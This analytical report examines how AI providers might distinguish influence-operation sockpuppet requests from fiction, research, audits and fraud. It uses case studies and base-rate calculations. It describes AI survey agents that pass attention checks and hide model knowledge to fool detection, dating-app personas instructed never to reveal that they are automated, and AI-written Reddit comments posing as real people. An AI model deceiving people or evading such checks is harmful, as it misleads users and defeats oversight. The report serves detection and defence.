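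NVIDIA's *Designing Nemotron-Personas* explains how the company creates its personas. A program first draws scores for five personality traits. It then draws demographic attributes from a statistical model of how those attributes occur together, which prevents errors such as a three-year-old surgeon. A language model uses these traits and attributes to write each person's background, skills, ambitions and hobbies, and then writes the persona descriptions. The process is much like building a silicon sample, except that the personas are not asked any questions.

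A collection of a million people has about one entry for every 270 American adults. If it follows the population closely, a county with 50,000 adults should have around 185 entries, more than enough for the request for forty residents. Either a pollster or a sockpuppet operator could take the forty from the collection.

The operator would still have to add political views, posts and photographs. The field list in NVIDIA's *Nemotron Personas (en_US)* (2025) includes names, jobs, towns and postcodes, but none of these. NVIDIA shows users how to add fields with a language model, using each person's relationship with technology as an example. If the operator added political views through a commercial model, the provider would see a request to extend existing personas rather than invent new ones.

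Some other collections have more of what a fake account needs. *Synthia* (2025) released personas built from real social media posts, along with data on how the original accounts were connected. *Demand-Side Measurement for Generative Engine Optimization* (2026) describes about a million invented shoppers with roughly five search queries each. *MatrAIx* (2026) may have the largest collection, with 8.3 billion records, about one for every person alive, but it released only a million of them.

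*Persona Generators* (2026) presents software that invents a varied population for whatever setting a user describes. Its stated purposes include testing products on people with unusual opinions, including hostile opinions that models normally suppress. The paper acknowledges that the same software could help someone create bots or run a disinformation campaign.

Because of these downloads, the fact that a user never asks for personas is weaker evidence that they aren't running a sockpuppet network. The effect on the remaining requests is less clear. If researchers and software developers mostly switch to downloads while operators keep asking chatbots, a request becomes more suspicious. But operators with technical staff can download files too, and a novelist who wants six neighbours probably won't search a million records.

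### Audits with real accounts

Some researchers create accounts for invented people on real social media sites to test what the sites show to different kinds of users. These tests, called algorithm audits, often use such accounts because outsiders can rarely inspect the recommendation software. Auditors call these accounts sock puppets too.

Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026), in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, audited X just after the 2024 American presidential election. They created 14 personas from census data and the Pew Research Center's political typology, which sorts Americans into nine groups such as "Faith and Flag Conservatives" and "Outsider Left". They planned 80 accounts for each persona, or 1,120 in total, but account verification problems left them with 826. For each post an account saw, GPT-4o received the post and the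 persona and selected whether to like the post, follow its author, read the replies or ignore it.

X's algorithmic feed contained about 39% more toxic posts and 23% more right-leaning posts than the chronological feed of accounts each persona followed. It did not contain significantly more left-leaning posts.

As GPT-4o's provider, OpenAI could have seen political personas for hundreds of accounts reacting to real posts during an election period. Anthropic saw almost the same thing in its 2025 commercial case. The auditors also made a bulk request, asking GPT-4o for 100 plausible full names for each persona. They took steps to keep X from suspending the accounts, such as matching each account's internet address to its supposed location, as Meliorator did.

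The accounts never posted anything. A provider could partly see this from the prompts, because the auditors didn't offer GPT-4o the option to comment or share. But it couldn't know whether the user was writing posts with some other tool.

Liking and following still affect other people a little. The auditors told GPT-4o to act on at least one in every five posts. Over more than 200,000 posts, that would be about 40,000 actions, although some of these only opened the replies. Meliorator's simplest bots also only liked things, so an account that writes nothing may still be dishonest. The posts that the user sends to the model are a better clue. Auditors send whatever the site shows them, while an operator promoting a broadcaster will keep sending that broadcaster's posts.

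A request for near-identical people also suggests an audit, because a sockpuppet operator would normally avoid them. In the audit of X, all 80 accounts for a persona had the same personality and politics. Some differed from the rest only in the age, gender or location they showed to X, which let the researchers test whether X treated them differently. *Why am I seeing this* (2024) describes a similar tool for ordinary users, which copies an invented person but changes, for example, their income and gives them a job to match.

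### Simulated platforms

Other researchers build imitation sites and keep their fictional users inside them. *SentinelBench* (2026), a test for AI agents that monitor apps over long periods, has 100 invented users with biographies, profile photos and accounts on ten imitation services. A request for profiles on several named sites would normally suggest real accounts, but a provider could recognise names such as MicroGram and MicroHub as imitations if the request included them.

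*TeleTwin* (Antonakaki and Ioannidis, 2026) simulates part of Telegram, a messaging app with public channels that broadcast to subscribers, to study influence operations. On the real Telegram, researchers seldom know for certain which channels are secretly working together, so they can't easily measure how well detection software works. Antonakaki and Ioannidis avoided this problem by creating the campaigns themselves.

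Researchers collected 1.07 million messages from 195 public channels that covered the wars in Gaza and Iran. They then used a language model to simulate 100 of those channels, based on each one's description, sample posts and usual posting habits. The simulated channels responded when the war between Iran and Israel began in June 2025, without being instructed to. But their posts about the conflicts only roughly doubled that day, while those of the real channels rose more than tenfold.

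The invented campaigns had 5, 10 or 20 channels, and in the main tests the researchers inserted them into the real message data. Each channel copied the style of a real one and published ten ordinary posts a day as cover, along with up to four posts that spread a rumour. In some campaigns every channel reworded the rumour, and in others half the channels wrote in Russian.

Software that compared the meaning of posts easily found the campaigns that spread the rumour four times a day, even across languages. It did poorly when each channel mentioned a vaguer rumour only once a day. In that case, an analyst who checked the ten most suspicious channels would have found, on average, at most one campaign channel.

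When the researchers put campaigns inside the simulation, the software could hardly find them. By its measure, the ordinary simulated channels were about 40 times more alike than the real ones, so every simulated channel looked coordinated. This fits Park and colleagues' finding that simulated people vary too little. A provider that tested its detection methods only on a simulated public could therefore badly misjudge how well they would work on a real one.

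The researchers ran an open-weight model on their own hardware, so no provider saw the prompts. A commercial provider would have seen the model rewrite a rumour in ten borrowed voices and write cover posts about that day's real news, which together are very strong signs of an influence operation. But the rumours concerned invented organisations or vague events, and any links used a web domain reserved for examples, which would have been evidence against one. The researchers posted nothing to Telegram and withheld the campaign texts and prompts when they published their data.

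### What a provider can check

The provider can see some of the differences between this research and an influence operation in the requests, but has only the user's word for others.

| Difference from an operation | What the provider could see | What the user could merely assert |
|---|---|---|
| The people answer a questionnaire | The questions and the list of possible answers | Nobody will present the answers as coming from real people |
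| The environment is closed | Imitation site names, fictional organisations and links that lead nowhere | Nobody will copy the text to a real site |
| The accounts watch but don't speak | The actions the model can choose from, and no requests for posts | No other tool or person is writing posts for the accounts |
| An ethics board approved the work | A letter or reference number, if the user supplies one | The approval is real and covers what the user is doing |

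The questionnaire is probably the most useful of these, because fixed answers such as "strongly agree" are of little use on social media. Such answers could still be used for fraud, since people also use language models to pose as paid survey-takers. Signs of a closed environment are easier to fake, because an operator can change the names afterwards.

Ethics approval is the hardest to judge from a prompt. Anyone can type that a university has approved their study, and a provider would have to contact the university to check. Approval also covers a particular design. Morosini and colleagues say they obtained an exception from their institutional review board, the committee that oversees research involving people, and stress that their accounts did not post. They write that letting the accounts publish would require much more careful oversight, because the posts could directly affect real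 users. A provider can't assume that academics will never take that step, since researchers in the Zurich Reddit experiment had AI-written personas comment to people who didn't know the personas were AI-written.

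## Invented people used in fraud, covert marketing and undercover research

A provider may correctly infer that a user who asks for dozens of invented people means to deceive someone, but wrongly conclude that the user is running an influence operation. People also invent job applicants, girlfriends, lawyers, customers and survey-takers, usually for money. Some researchers, police officers and reporters invent people for purposes they are willing to defend.

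### Job applicants

In June 2025 OpenAI described users who appeared to be applying for remote technology jobs under false identities. It couldn't tell where they were, but their methods resembled those used in schemes that others had attributed to North Korea. The organisers gave ChatGPT job descriptions, skill templates and persona profiles, and ran scripts in a loop to turn these into résumés with consistent work histories, degrees and references. Other users, probably contractors, used ChatGPT to complete applications and to write to the organisers about their pay and the personas.

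A résumé needs details that a social media bio can leave out. Someone who claims six years at one company needs dates that fit the degree before it and the job after it, and probably a referee. Political opinions would only hurt the application. The user may also paste in a real job advertisement, as honest applicants do, though each of them applies under only one identity.

The first requests can look harmless. Microsoft's *AI as tradecraft* (2026) reports that a North Korean group used AI tools to list names suited to a particular culture and matching email address formats. Its example is a request for 100 Greek names, which a novelist could also send. The group also put versions of one AI-generated photo on several people's résumés.

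Other applicants seem to build an identity one field at a time. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) uses simulated prompts to show how North Korean workers used Claude. In one set, the user asks which country the name Isabella Martinez comes from, which country the University of Technology Sydney is in, and what an Australian phone number looks like.

Most of these workers' requests came after the invented person had been hired. About 80% of their use of Claude was consistent with holding a job, and much of it was ordinary programming. One simulated prompt is a request to explain a cheerful message about a picnic. By this stage, a sockpuppet operator would be asking for posts.

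### Dating profiles and false lawyers

A scammer usually has to make contact, stir up a strong emotion and then extract money. OpenAI calls these steps the ping, the zing and the sting, and invented people are most useful for the zing. Its February 2026 report describes a network, very likely in Cambodia, that advertised a dating service to Indonesian men interested in golf and yachts. A chatbot posing as a receptionist asked each man to choose a type of woman from a menu, then sent him to Telegram. The dating sites showed invented profiles of "available girls" and a feed congratulating invented clients on winning prizes. The men paid more and more for a series of "missions". The scammers' prompts suggested they were taking thousands of dollars a day, though OpenAI couldn't verify this.

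Another network posed as law firms that recovered money for victims of earlier scams. Its users had ChatGPT make attorney registration records and bar association membership cards for the invented lawyers. The network's most common request was for translation. A film-maker might want a fake membership card as a prop, but would have little reason to ask for translations of a worried client's messages.

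A Chinese studio passed off AI personas as real members of its dating apps. The personas sent about 2.36 million messages in two weeks, roughly 500 each, and customers paid to keep talking. According to Anthropic, the studio instructed the personas never to disclose that they were automated and to deflect requests for photos or video calls. An honest companion app might also want its characters to stay in role, but its customers know they are talking to software, so few of them are likely to ask for a live video call.

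One account can also serve many unconnected scammers. Anthropic's 2025 report describes a Telegram bot, marketed for romance scams, that had more than 10,000 monthly users and advertised Claude as its "high EQ model". If such a bot sends all its users' requests through a single account, a provider could mistake thousands of separate customers for one network.

### Reviewers and influencers

A fake reviewer may need only a name and an opinion of a product, so someone producing fake reviews is more likely to ask for fifty reviews than for fifty people, much as political operators tend to ask for comments. In the United States, a Federal Trade Commission rule in force since October 2024 prohibits businesses from writing, buying or selling reviews by people who don't exist, including reviews written with AI. It also prohibits buying or selling fake followers and views when the buyer uses them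 to exaggerate their influence for commercial purposes. The rule doesn't cover sockpuppets that only post political opinions.

An AI-made influencer needs one detailed persona and a steady supply of pictures. The account isn't deceptive if its followers know she is AI-made. But a post saying that a face cream cleared her skin misleads followers who think she is a real woman, because nobody had that experience.

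Some marketing firms also run covert political campaigns. Comm&Sense, a marketing company, ran High Five, the operation that flooded Philippine social media with political comments. The company also used ChatGPT to produce commercial marketing material and to write pitches for its covert commenting, apparently for current and future clients. A reviewer who saw only the commercial work could have taken the account for an ordinary advertising agency's.

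### Fake survey-takers

Synthetic respondents are legitimate when the pollster knows they are synthetic. But many survey companies pay people to answer questions online, and someone with an AI agent could collect the payment repeatedly under different identities.

Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an agent that answered online surveys as invented people, to show that it could be done. For each survey, a program drew an age, gender, race, education, income, state and party using weights based on census estimates. OpenAI's o4-mini then answered as that person and kept a record of its earlier answers. Other software moved the mouse and typed the answers one key at a time, with occasional typing errors.

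The agent passed 99.8% of 6,000 trials of standard attention checks, the questions that survey companies use to catch careless people and simple bots. It also withheld knowledge to fit a persona's education. Personas with postgraduate degrees named 95.5% of American state capitals correctly, while those who hadn't finished high school named 30.0%. One question told humans to type 17 and language models to type the first five digits of pi, and the agent always typed 17.

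Because a program generated the personas, Westwood didn't need to ask a model to invent people. A provider would have seen a persona and a questionnaire, as it would with an honest silicon sample. The clearest difference was in the instructions, which told the model to write at the persona's level of education and imitate human limitations. A pollster trying to predict a county's vote wouldn't need the writing to match each voter.

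#### How many there are

Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, looked for AI agents on seven platforms. They first tried 12 tests on AI agents and on 211 people who took the survey in person, and kept the five that best separated the two groups. Typing rhythm was the most effective test. Of the people tested in person, 2.4% failed at least one of the five, compared with 6.0% of respondents on Prolific and 41.0% on a panel drawn from Amazon's Mechanical Turk. On the other five platforms, the rate was between 8.6% and 19.6%.

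These figures only approximate the shares of AI agents, since real people at home may paste in answers or look things up. The gap between Prolific and the in-person group was also small enough to be chance. Still, human carelessness probably can't explain a figure of 41%.

The five tests caught every fully autonomous agent whose designer didn't know the tests, including agents running an extended version of Westwood's prompt. One designer who knew the tests built an agent that evaded them, but it cost $6.23 to run on a survey that paid $1. At that rate, adding 500 responses to a poll would cost about $3,100. That would deter a thief seeking the $500 in payments more than a political campaign that wants to look popular, for which $3,100 is cheap.

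The operator would also need 500 accounts that the survey company trusts. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, argue that passing one survey is much easier than staying on a managed panel, where the company checks devices and tracks each member's behaviour over time. One of them works for Prolific and another used to advise it, and the journal that published Westwood's study rejected their letter. Their objection is still good, because Westwood didn't test whether the agent could keep an account. An agent that had to keep one for months would need a lasting identity, much as a sockpuppet does.

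### The Reddit experiment

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers linked to the University of Zurich secretly ran 34 accounts on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. They wanted to know whether AI could change people's minds. For each post, language models generated 16 possible replies, another model selected the best, and the researchers checked it before posting. Some replies drew on a model's estimates of the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics.

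The accounts claimed to be a rape victim, a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter and a worker at a domestic violence shelter, among others, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*. Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, analysed 1,532 of the comments and found that 42.9% claimed an identity. Nearly two-thirds appealed to personal experience, while only 3.9% appealed to credentials. The comments were spread over 1,515 discussions, so an account seldom had to match its earlier claims, and the models could invent a suitable person for each reply. The published method requires no list of personas, but it does require giving the models a stranger's post and guesses about that stranger, which should worry a provider more than a list would.

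The researchers said that telling people about the AI would have made the study unfeasible, and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the forum's rules. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reports that they also argued the results would help platforms defend themselves. The first point has some support. Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries* cites two psychologists, Gillian Murphy and Ciara Greene, who say that some research on misinformation is impossible without deception because people behave differently once they are suspicious. They add that participants should still know they are in a study and consent to the use of their data.

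Nobody on the forum had that choice. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called the experiment "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen", according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). The bioethicist Samia Hurst told Horizons, in *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), that researchers must inform participants of even low risks. The forum's moderators pointed out that OpenAI had tested persuasion on a downloaded copy of the forum. Such a test can't show whether an AI-written reply changes the mind of the person who receives it, but researchers could test that with volunteers.

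The objections seem stronger than the defence. The need for realism might justify hiding that a model wrote the comments, but it hardly explains why the accounts had to pose as rape survivors.

A university ethics committee had reviewed the plan in April 2024, called it "exceptionally challenging" and advised the researchers to follow Reddit's rules. The university says the lead researcher left that September and started the study afterwards. A provider that accepted the review as proof of good conduct would have been misled. The researchers later apologised and decided not to publish. Reddit's spam filters eventually hid 21 of the 34 accounts on their own, according to Administrata's repost of the 404 Media story.

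The experiment was a covert attempt to sway opinion, so it fits a literal definition of an influence operation. But the accounts shared no cause, because each reply argued against whatever view a stranger had posted. Accounts in a political network would normally argue for the same positions everywhere.

### Police, reporters and armies

Police officers have long posed as children or drug buyers online, and some American departments now use AI for this. 404 Media's *This College Protester Isn't Real, It's an AI-Powered Undercover Bot for Cops* reports that departments near the Mexican border were paying hundreds of thousands of dollars for Overwatch, a product from Massive Blue. Its personas include a 14-year-old boy, pimps and escorts, according to Criminal Legal News' *AI Honeypots*. The Blaze's *New AI policing program could entrap innocent Americans*, an opinion column, says that a department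 can have up to 50 personas.

The case for such personas is strongest when the suspect is an adult looking for a child, because he might otherwise find a real one. It is much weaker for the "college protesters" whom Massive Blue's product also targets, because protest is usually legal. Critics also worry about entrapment, in which a persona talks someone into a crime they wouldn't otherwise have committed. A program could do that more often than an officer because it can hold many conversations at once. 404 Media describes the technology as unproven.

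Reporters generally need fewer invented people. Before the American elections of 2022, the BBC's Marianna Spring created social media accounts for five fictional voters to see what the sites recommended to each. As in the academic audit of X, accounts that only read and follow do little harm to other users, though they still break the rules of many sites. A reporter who uses such accounts to chat with real voters is deceiving them as well, and newsroom codes generally allow that only for important stories that nobody can get openly.

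Governments use covert personas for spying and propaganda. In 2024 The Intercept published a document in which the US Joint Special Operations Command sought technology to create convincing fictional people online, with matching photographs, video and audio. The same year, Reuters found at least 300 accounts on X that matched former officials' descriptions of a secret American military campaign against China's Covid vaccine in the Philippines. The Pentagon said it used social media to counter foreign influence and that China had falsely blamed the United States for the virus. Public health experts objected that the campaign could have led to deaths by discouraging vaccination.

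A persona used only to gather intelligence may have no message to spread. The vaccine campaign was a political sockpuppet network, and the operators' being American would give a provider no reason to classify it differently.

### Telling them apart from political networks

The profile itself may give some indication of what a user is doing, but the next request usually gives more.

| Use | Details the persona is likely to need | Likely next request |
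|---|---|---|
| Fake job applicant | Employment dates, degree, references | Interview answers, then code and work emails |
| Romance scam | Age, looks, interests | Private replies that lead to a payment |
| False lawyer | Firm, licence, membership card | Messages to a client about fees |
| Fake review | A name, perhaps a purchase | Claims about a product |
| Fake survey-taker | Census-style demographics | Answers to set questions |
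| Police persona | An age or background that attracts suspects | Private conversation with a suspect |
| Political network | Home town, views, short bio | Public posts that repeat shared messages |

A shared message is probably the best evidence of a political network, especially when it concerns a public issue and comes from supposedly unconnected people. Payment suggests fraud, though commercial operators also charge clients for political work. Private messages are a less reliable sign, since the users in VAGue Focus wrote both private messages and public posts.

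A provider often doesn't need to know the user's purpose before it acts. OpenAI and Anthropic both forbid using fake people to deceive others, whether for votes or money, so either company could close an account on clear evidence of deception without knowing the motive. The purpose matters more in disputed cases, such as a reporter's account that never posts. That account may not mislead anyone about where content comes from, so it is less clear that Anthropic's rule on fake personas covers it.

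Who else can help also depends on what the invented people are used for. An employer can check an applicant's identity and a bank may be able to stop a victim's transfer, while a social media company is better able to find the rest of a political network. A romance scam may be more urgent than a political network, since the victim could lose money that day and many political comments reach almost nobody.

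A provider that recorded every deceptive persona request as political would overcount influence operations. If it counted only innocent users as mistakes, it would also overstate how well bulk persona requests identify those operations, because it would miss other mistakes, such as flagged romance scammers.

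## How much the signal is worth: base rates and a worked calculation

A request for invented people can resemble an influence operation's in several ways and still come from someone else. The table compares a typical operation with 13 lookalikes. Most entries are generalisations from a few cases, and many real requests won't fit them.

| Use | Number of people | Population imitated | Political views | Bio format | Pictures | Past posts | Likely next request |
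|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence operation | A few to about 1,000 | Residents of a target country | Usual, often with set conclusions | Short, fits a social media profile | Realistic portraits | Everyday filler | Public posts with a shared message |
| Product design | One to about five | The product's expected users | Rare | A page on goals and frustrations | One portrait each | Rare | An interview or a reaction to a prototype |
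| Fiction | A few to a few dozen | People in the story's setting | When the plot needs them | Notes, often with secrets and relationships | Sometimes | When the plot needs them | Scenes and dialogue |
| Games | Dozens to hundreds | Residents of an invented or real place | Common, often loyalty to a faction | Notes or data fields | Character art | Sometimes, for a phone in the game | Spoken lines, schedules and quests |
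| Software testing | Hundreds to thousands | Expected users, or nobody in particular | Rare | Short, fits the app | Any that fill the space | Common for social apps | A file or program that loads the profiles |
| Survey research | Hundreds or more | A real population, in exact proportions | Usual | A list of attributes or a backstory | None | None | A questionnaire |
| Audit of a social media site | A few personas, up to hundreds of accounts | Types of voter or customer | Common | A description of tastes and opinions | Rare | None | Choices to like or follow |
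| Simulated platform | Dozens to hundreds | Users or channels of a real site | Common | An account description | Sometimes | Common | Posts for a closed site |
| Fake job applicant | One to dozens | Qualified workers | None | A résumé | A headshot | None | Interview answers, then code |
| Romance scam | A few to thousands | Attractive strangers | None | A dating profile | Several of each person | Rare | Private messages |
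| False lawyer | A few | Licensed lawyers | None | A page on a firm's website | A headshot or membership card | None | Messages about fees |
| Fake reviews | Often none, only names | Customers | None | A name | Rare | Rare | Claims about a product |
| Fake survey-taker | One for each paid response | Members of a survey panel | When the survey asks | Demographic fields | None | None | Answers to set questions |
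| Police persona | One to about 50 | People who might attract suspects | Sometimes | A background story | Realistic portraits | Sometimes | A private conversation with a suspect |

In every column except the last, at least one honest use looks much like the sockpuppet operation. The user's next request better distinguishes honest uses from the operation, but the user may send it to another company's model.

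Even a request that matches the top row perfectly may be unlikely to come from an influence operator. The odds also depend on how many people do each kind of work, and operators are probably rare.

### Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule combines the evidence in a request with the rarity of operators. It is simplest with odds:

odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio

The odds before the provider considers any signal come from the base rate, which is the share of all users who are running an influence operation. If one user in 50,000 is running one, the odds are 1 to 49,999. The likelihood ratio is how many times as often a signal appears among influence operators as among other users.

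A feature that is equally common in both groups has a ratio of 1 and leaves the odds unchanged, while a ratio below 1 lowers them. Suppose that, among users who ask for many invented people, 2% of operators and 40% of others want the characters to have marriages and feuds. The ratio is 0.05, so this request divides the odds of an operation by 20.

### An example with invented figures

All the figures in this example are invented. Out of a million accounts, 20 run influence operations. Eight of those 20 (40%) make a bulk persona request, as do 5,000 of the other 999,980 accounts (about 0.5%). The likelihood ratio is 40% divided by 0.5%, or about 80.

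A provider that flagged every bulk persona request would flag 5,008 accounts, and only 1 in 626 would belong to an operator. Such a request makes an account about 80 times more likely to belong to an operator, but the probability before the request is only 1 in 50,000.

Now suppose the provider looks for flagged users who also want bios ready to paste into a social media site and help managing many accounts. According to OpenAI, the operators of the "Data Center Bandwagon" campaign sought this kind of account-management help, asking for code to automate logins and manage interactions across several social media sites. If 50% of flagged operators and 1% of other flagged users ask for both, 4 operators and 50 others remain.

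Finally, suppose that 80% of those operators and 2% of those others ask for partisan posts for the personas to publish. That leaves 3.2 operators and 1 other.

| What the provider has seen | Operators | Others | Likelihood ratio of the latest evidence | Chance that the account belongs to an operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 20 | 999,980 | – | 1 in 50,000 |
| A bulk persona request | 8 | 5,000 | About 80 | 1 in 626 |
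| Also platform-ready bios and account-management requests | 4 | 50 | 50 | 7% |
| Also partisan posts for the personas | 3.2 | 1 | 40 | 76% |

The 3.2 is an average. Among five million accounts, we would expect 16 operators and 5 other users to have all these features. Those other users might include a novelist writing about a troll farm or a researcher simulating one.

The answer depends heavily on the base rate. If only 2 accounts in a million ran operations, 0.32 operators would remain beside the same 1 other, and the chance would fall from 76% to about 24%. A reviewer could not tell from the conversations which base rate applied, because the requests would be identical in both cases.

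### The base-rate fallacy

It is a base-rate fallacy to conclude that most users who show a feature are operators just because the feature is 80 times more common among operators. Computer security researchers met the same fallacy in intrusion detection, the monitoring of computer systems for signs of a break-in. Axelsson (1999) argued in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* that the rate of false alarms is the factor that limits the performance of an intrusion detection system.

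The same is true of the invented example. Even if every operator made a bulk persona request, instead of 40% of them, the provider would flag 20 operators among 5,020 accounts, or 1 in 251. To reach even odds while flagging 8 operators, it would need to cut the other 5,000 flagged accounts to 8.

A single signal may not be able to achieve a low enough false alarm rate. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, a later version of Axelsson's argument, warns that the necessary rate may sometimes be too low to achieve. Novelists and testers will keep asking for characters and test users, so a provider has to look for something else that few of them want.

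A signal that leaves an account probably innocent can still be useful. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* notes that acting on every signal is costly when hackers are rare, while ignoring signals makes the detection system useless. It proposes policies based on waiting times instead. In the invented example, the bulk persona request narrows a million accounts to 5,008, and most of the remaining narrowing comes from the later requests.

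In *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, Erbacher calls for studying false positives as deeply as true positives. Unless a provider publishes figures on how many innocent users a signal flags, nobody outside the provider can calculate the signal's likelihood ratio.

### How much each feature adds

The weights in the next table are judgements, because nobody has measured them. They apply to a user who has already asked for many invented people.

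| Feature | Weight as evidence of an operation | Features it often comes with |
|---|---|---|
| Name, age, job and town | Almost none | Nearly all the others |
| A mix of ages and backgrounds | Almost none | Political views |
| A character limit on bios | Weak | Usernames and portraits |
| A version of each bio for several named sites | Moderate | Character limits |
| One political conclusion, with a different reason for each person | Moderate | Partisan posts |
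| Casual snapshots of the same person in several places | Moderate | Everyday posts |
| Everyday posts scheduled for the coming months | Moderate | Snapshots |
| Replies to strangers' recent comments | Strong | Partisan posts |
| An instruction that nobody must connect the accounts | Strong | Account-management requests |
| Marriages, feuds or secrets among the people | Evidence against | Scenes and dialogue |
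| A questionnaire with fixed answers | Evidence against | Exact census proportions |

A provider might be tempted to turn these weights into numbers and multiply them. The worked example does multiply, but each percentage in it describes only the accounts that already have the earlier features. For two features, A and B, the correct calculation is:

ratio for A and B together = [P(A | operator) ÷ P(A | other)] × [P(B | A, operator) ÷ P(B | A, other)]

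Here P(B | A, operator) is the share of operators with feature A who also have feature B. A provider that measured A and B separately would not have this figure. Multiplying the separate ratios usually overstates the evidence because the features tend to occur together.

Suppose 50% of operators and 5% of others ask for usernames, and the same percentages ask for short bios. Each feature has a likelihood ratio of 10, so multiplying them gives 100. But a sign-up form may need both. If exactly the same users ask for both, 50% of operators and 5% of others have the pair, so the true ratio is still 10 and multiplying counts the same evidence twice.

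The same mistake could invalidate the worked example. Suppose the provider measured the 2% who want partisan posts among all 5,000 flagged others, not among the 50 who also want help with accounts. Some of those 50 probably work in marketing or campaigning, where political posts are routine. If 20% of the 50 wanted partisan posts, 10 others would remain instead of 1, and the chance of an operation would drop from 76% to 24%, the same drop as if operators were ten times rarer.

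Multiplying can also understate the evidence. Many novelists want American characters from varied backgrounds, and many programmers want code that logs in to a site, but few innocent users want both, as the Data Center Bandwagon operators did. If operators always combined two features while other users chose them independently, the percentages in the username example would become 50% for operators and 0.25% for other users. The true ratio would then be 200, twice the result of multiplying.

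To know which error it is making, a provider has to count how often features occur together in each group. There are enough innocent users for that, but there may be too few known operators. The 11 features in the table form 55 pairs, while OpenAI has exposed 30 influence operations.

### Why more people need not mean more suspicion

The size of a request is evidence of a sockpuppet operation only if operators are more likely than other users to ask for that many people. A request for 4,000 people sounds more alarming than one for forty, and might do more harm if both came from operators, but that doesn't make it more likely to have come from one. The percentages here are also invented, and describe users who have made a bulk persona request.

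| People requested | Share of operators | Share of others | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 20 | 20% | 50% | 0.4 |
| 20 to 199 | 60% | 20% | 3 |
| 200 to 1,999 | 18% | 20% | 0.9 |
| 2,000 or more | 2% | 10% | 0.2 |

In this example, a request for forty people makes a sockpuppet operation three times more likely, and a request for 4,000 makes it five times less likely. Real figures could follow a similar pattern, because an operator must register and keep active an account for each sockpuppet with its own identity, while a tester can load 4,000 profiles into a database at once and delete them the same day. Li and colleagues used models to write about a million personas for election simulations, far more than any documented operation requested.

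Operators of very large sockpuppet networks may not need a model to write their profiles, so a provider that flagged only requests for more than 1,000 fictional people would probably flag many survey researchers.

### Operators the signal misses

In the worked example, 12 of the 20 operators never make a bulk persona request, and another 4.8 make a request but lack at least one of the later features. A provider that waited for every feature before flagging an account would therefore miss 84% of the operators, although it would be right about 76% of the accounts it flagged.

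Never making a request is also poor evidence of innocence. Of the 994,992 accounts that never make one, 12 belong to operators. That is about 1 in 83,000, which is not much lower than the original 1 in 50,000.

The 40% may be far too high. Only 2 of the 27 published operations, or about 7%, clearly included a bulk persona request. Using 7% instead lowers the likelihood ratio of the request from about 80 to about 15, and the final chance from 76% to 37%. Counting the three partial cases as well raises the share to 19% and the final chance to about 60%. Neither 7% nor 19% is a good estimate, but the final chance depends heavily on which percentage is used.

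Operators who split their work between companies are even harder to catch. One provider might receive the persona request and another the partisan posts, so neither would have enough evidence to reach 76%.

Missed operators can also make a provider underestimate how often its method is right. Suppose it investigates the 4.2 accounts left at the end of the example and can confirm only 2 of the 3.2 operators. If it treats everyone else as innocent, it will conclude that its method is right 48% of the time instead of 76%, and it might abandon a method that works.

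### How often ordinary users ask for fiction

The 5,000 innocent accounts represent novelists, testers, researchers and everyone else who asks for invented people in bulk. No usage study reports how many such users there are. The closest figures cover fiction and role-play.

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) used a model to classify one message from each of about 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh, 2026) and *The Garden of Forking Prompts* (2026) used WildChat, a public collection of conversations from free chatbots that ran on OpenAI's models. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) studied OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to hundreds of models, and measured tokens, the short pieces of text that models process.

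| Study | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Chatterji and colleagues | ChatGPT messages, May 2024 to June 2025 | 1.4% writing fiction; 0.4% games and role-play |
| Gupta and colleagues | English WildChat conversations, April 2023 to May 2024 | 34% fiction; 7.1% with one conversation per user |
| *The Garden of Forking Prompts* | English WildChat prompts of at least 20 words | 10.8% story generation |
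| Aubakirova and colleagues | Tokens processed by open-weight models on OpenRouter, from mid-2025 | About 52% role-play |

The 1.4% comes from *What do people actually use ChatGPT for*, an Ars Technica article about Chatterji and colleagues' study.

These percentages differ so much partly because the studies count different things. In WildChat, 2% of the people who wrote fiction produced more than 80% of the fiction conversations. One user sent more than 30 similar requests for a time-travel story about the same news editor, Meredith Lexington. Those requests add a lot to the share of conversations about fiction, but they come from one user and involve very few invented people.

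The users differ too. WildChat's chatbots were free and needed no account, and Gupta and colleagues warn that WildChat's users don't represent ChatGPT users in general. OpenRouter's role-play category includes adult material, and long chats use more tokens than short ones. Aubakirova and colleagues think open-weight models attract role-players partly because their content filters are looser.

Users sent ChatGPT about 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025. If 1.4% of those involved fiction, that would be about 37 million messages a day. If only one in a thousand of these asked for a batch of characters (another invented figure), OpenAI would receive about 37,000 such requests a day from fiction writers alone.

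Chatterji and colleagues had no category for survey research or test data. They classed 0.4% of messages as data analysis, but a request to invent survey respondents could instead fall under creative ideation or programming. The study covered only consumer accounts, so it left out researchers and testers who send requests from their own programs.

OpenAI's newer figures are less detailed in this respect. According to the guide to its Signals data, the company publishes seven broad topics, with fiction grouped with editing and translation under "Writing", and role-play grouped with small talk under "Self-expression". OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) extends the figures to September 2026, but excludes business accounts and the programming tool Codex. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) mentions a finer classifier, with 53 categories, that the company uses for its own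 analysis.

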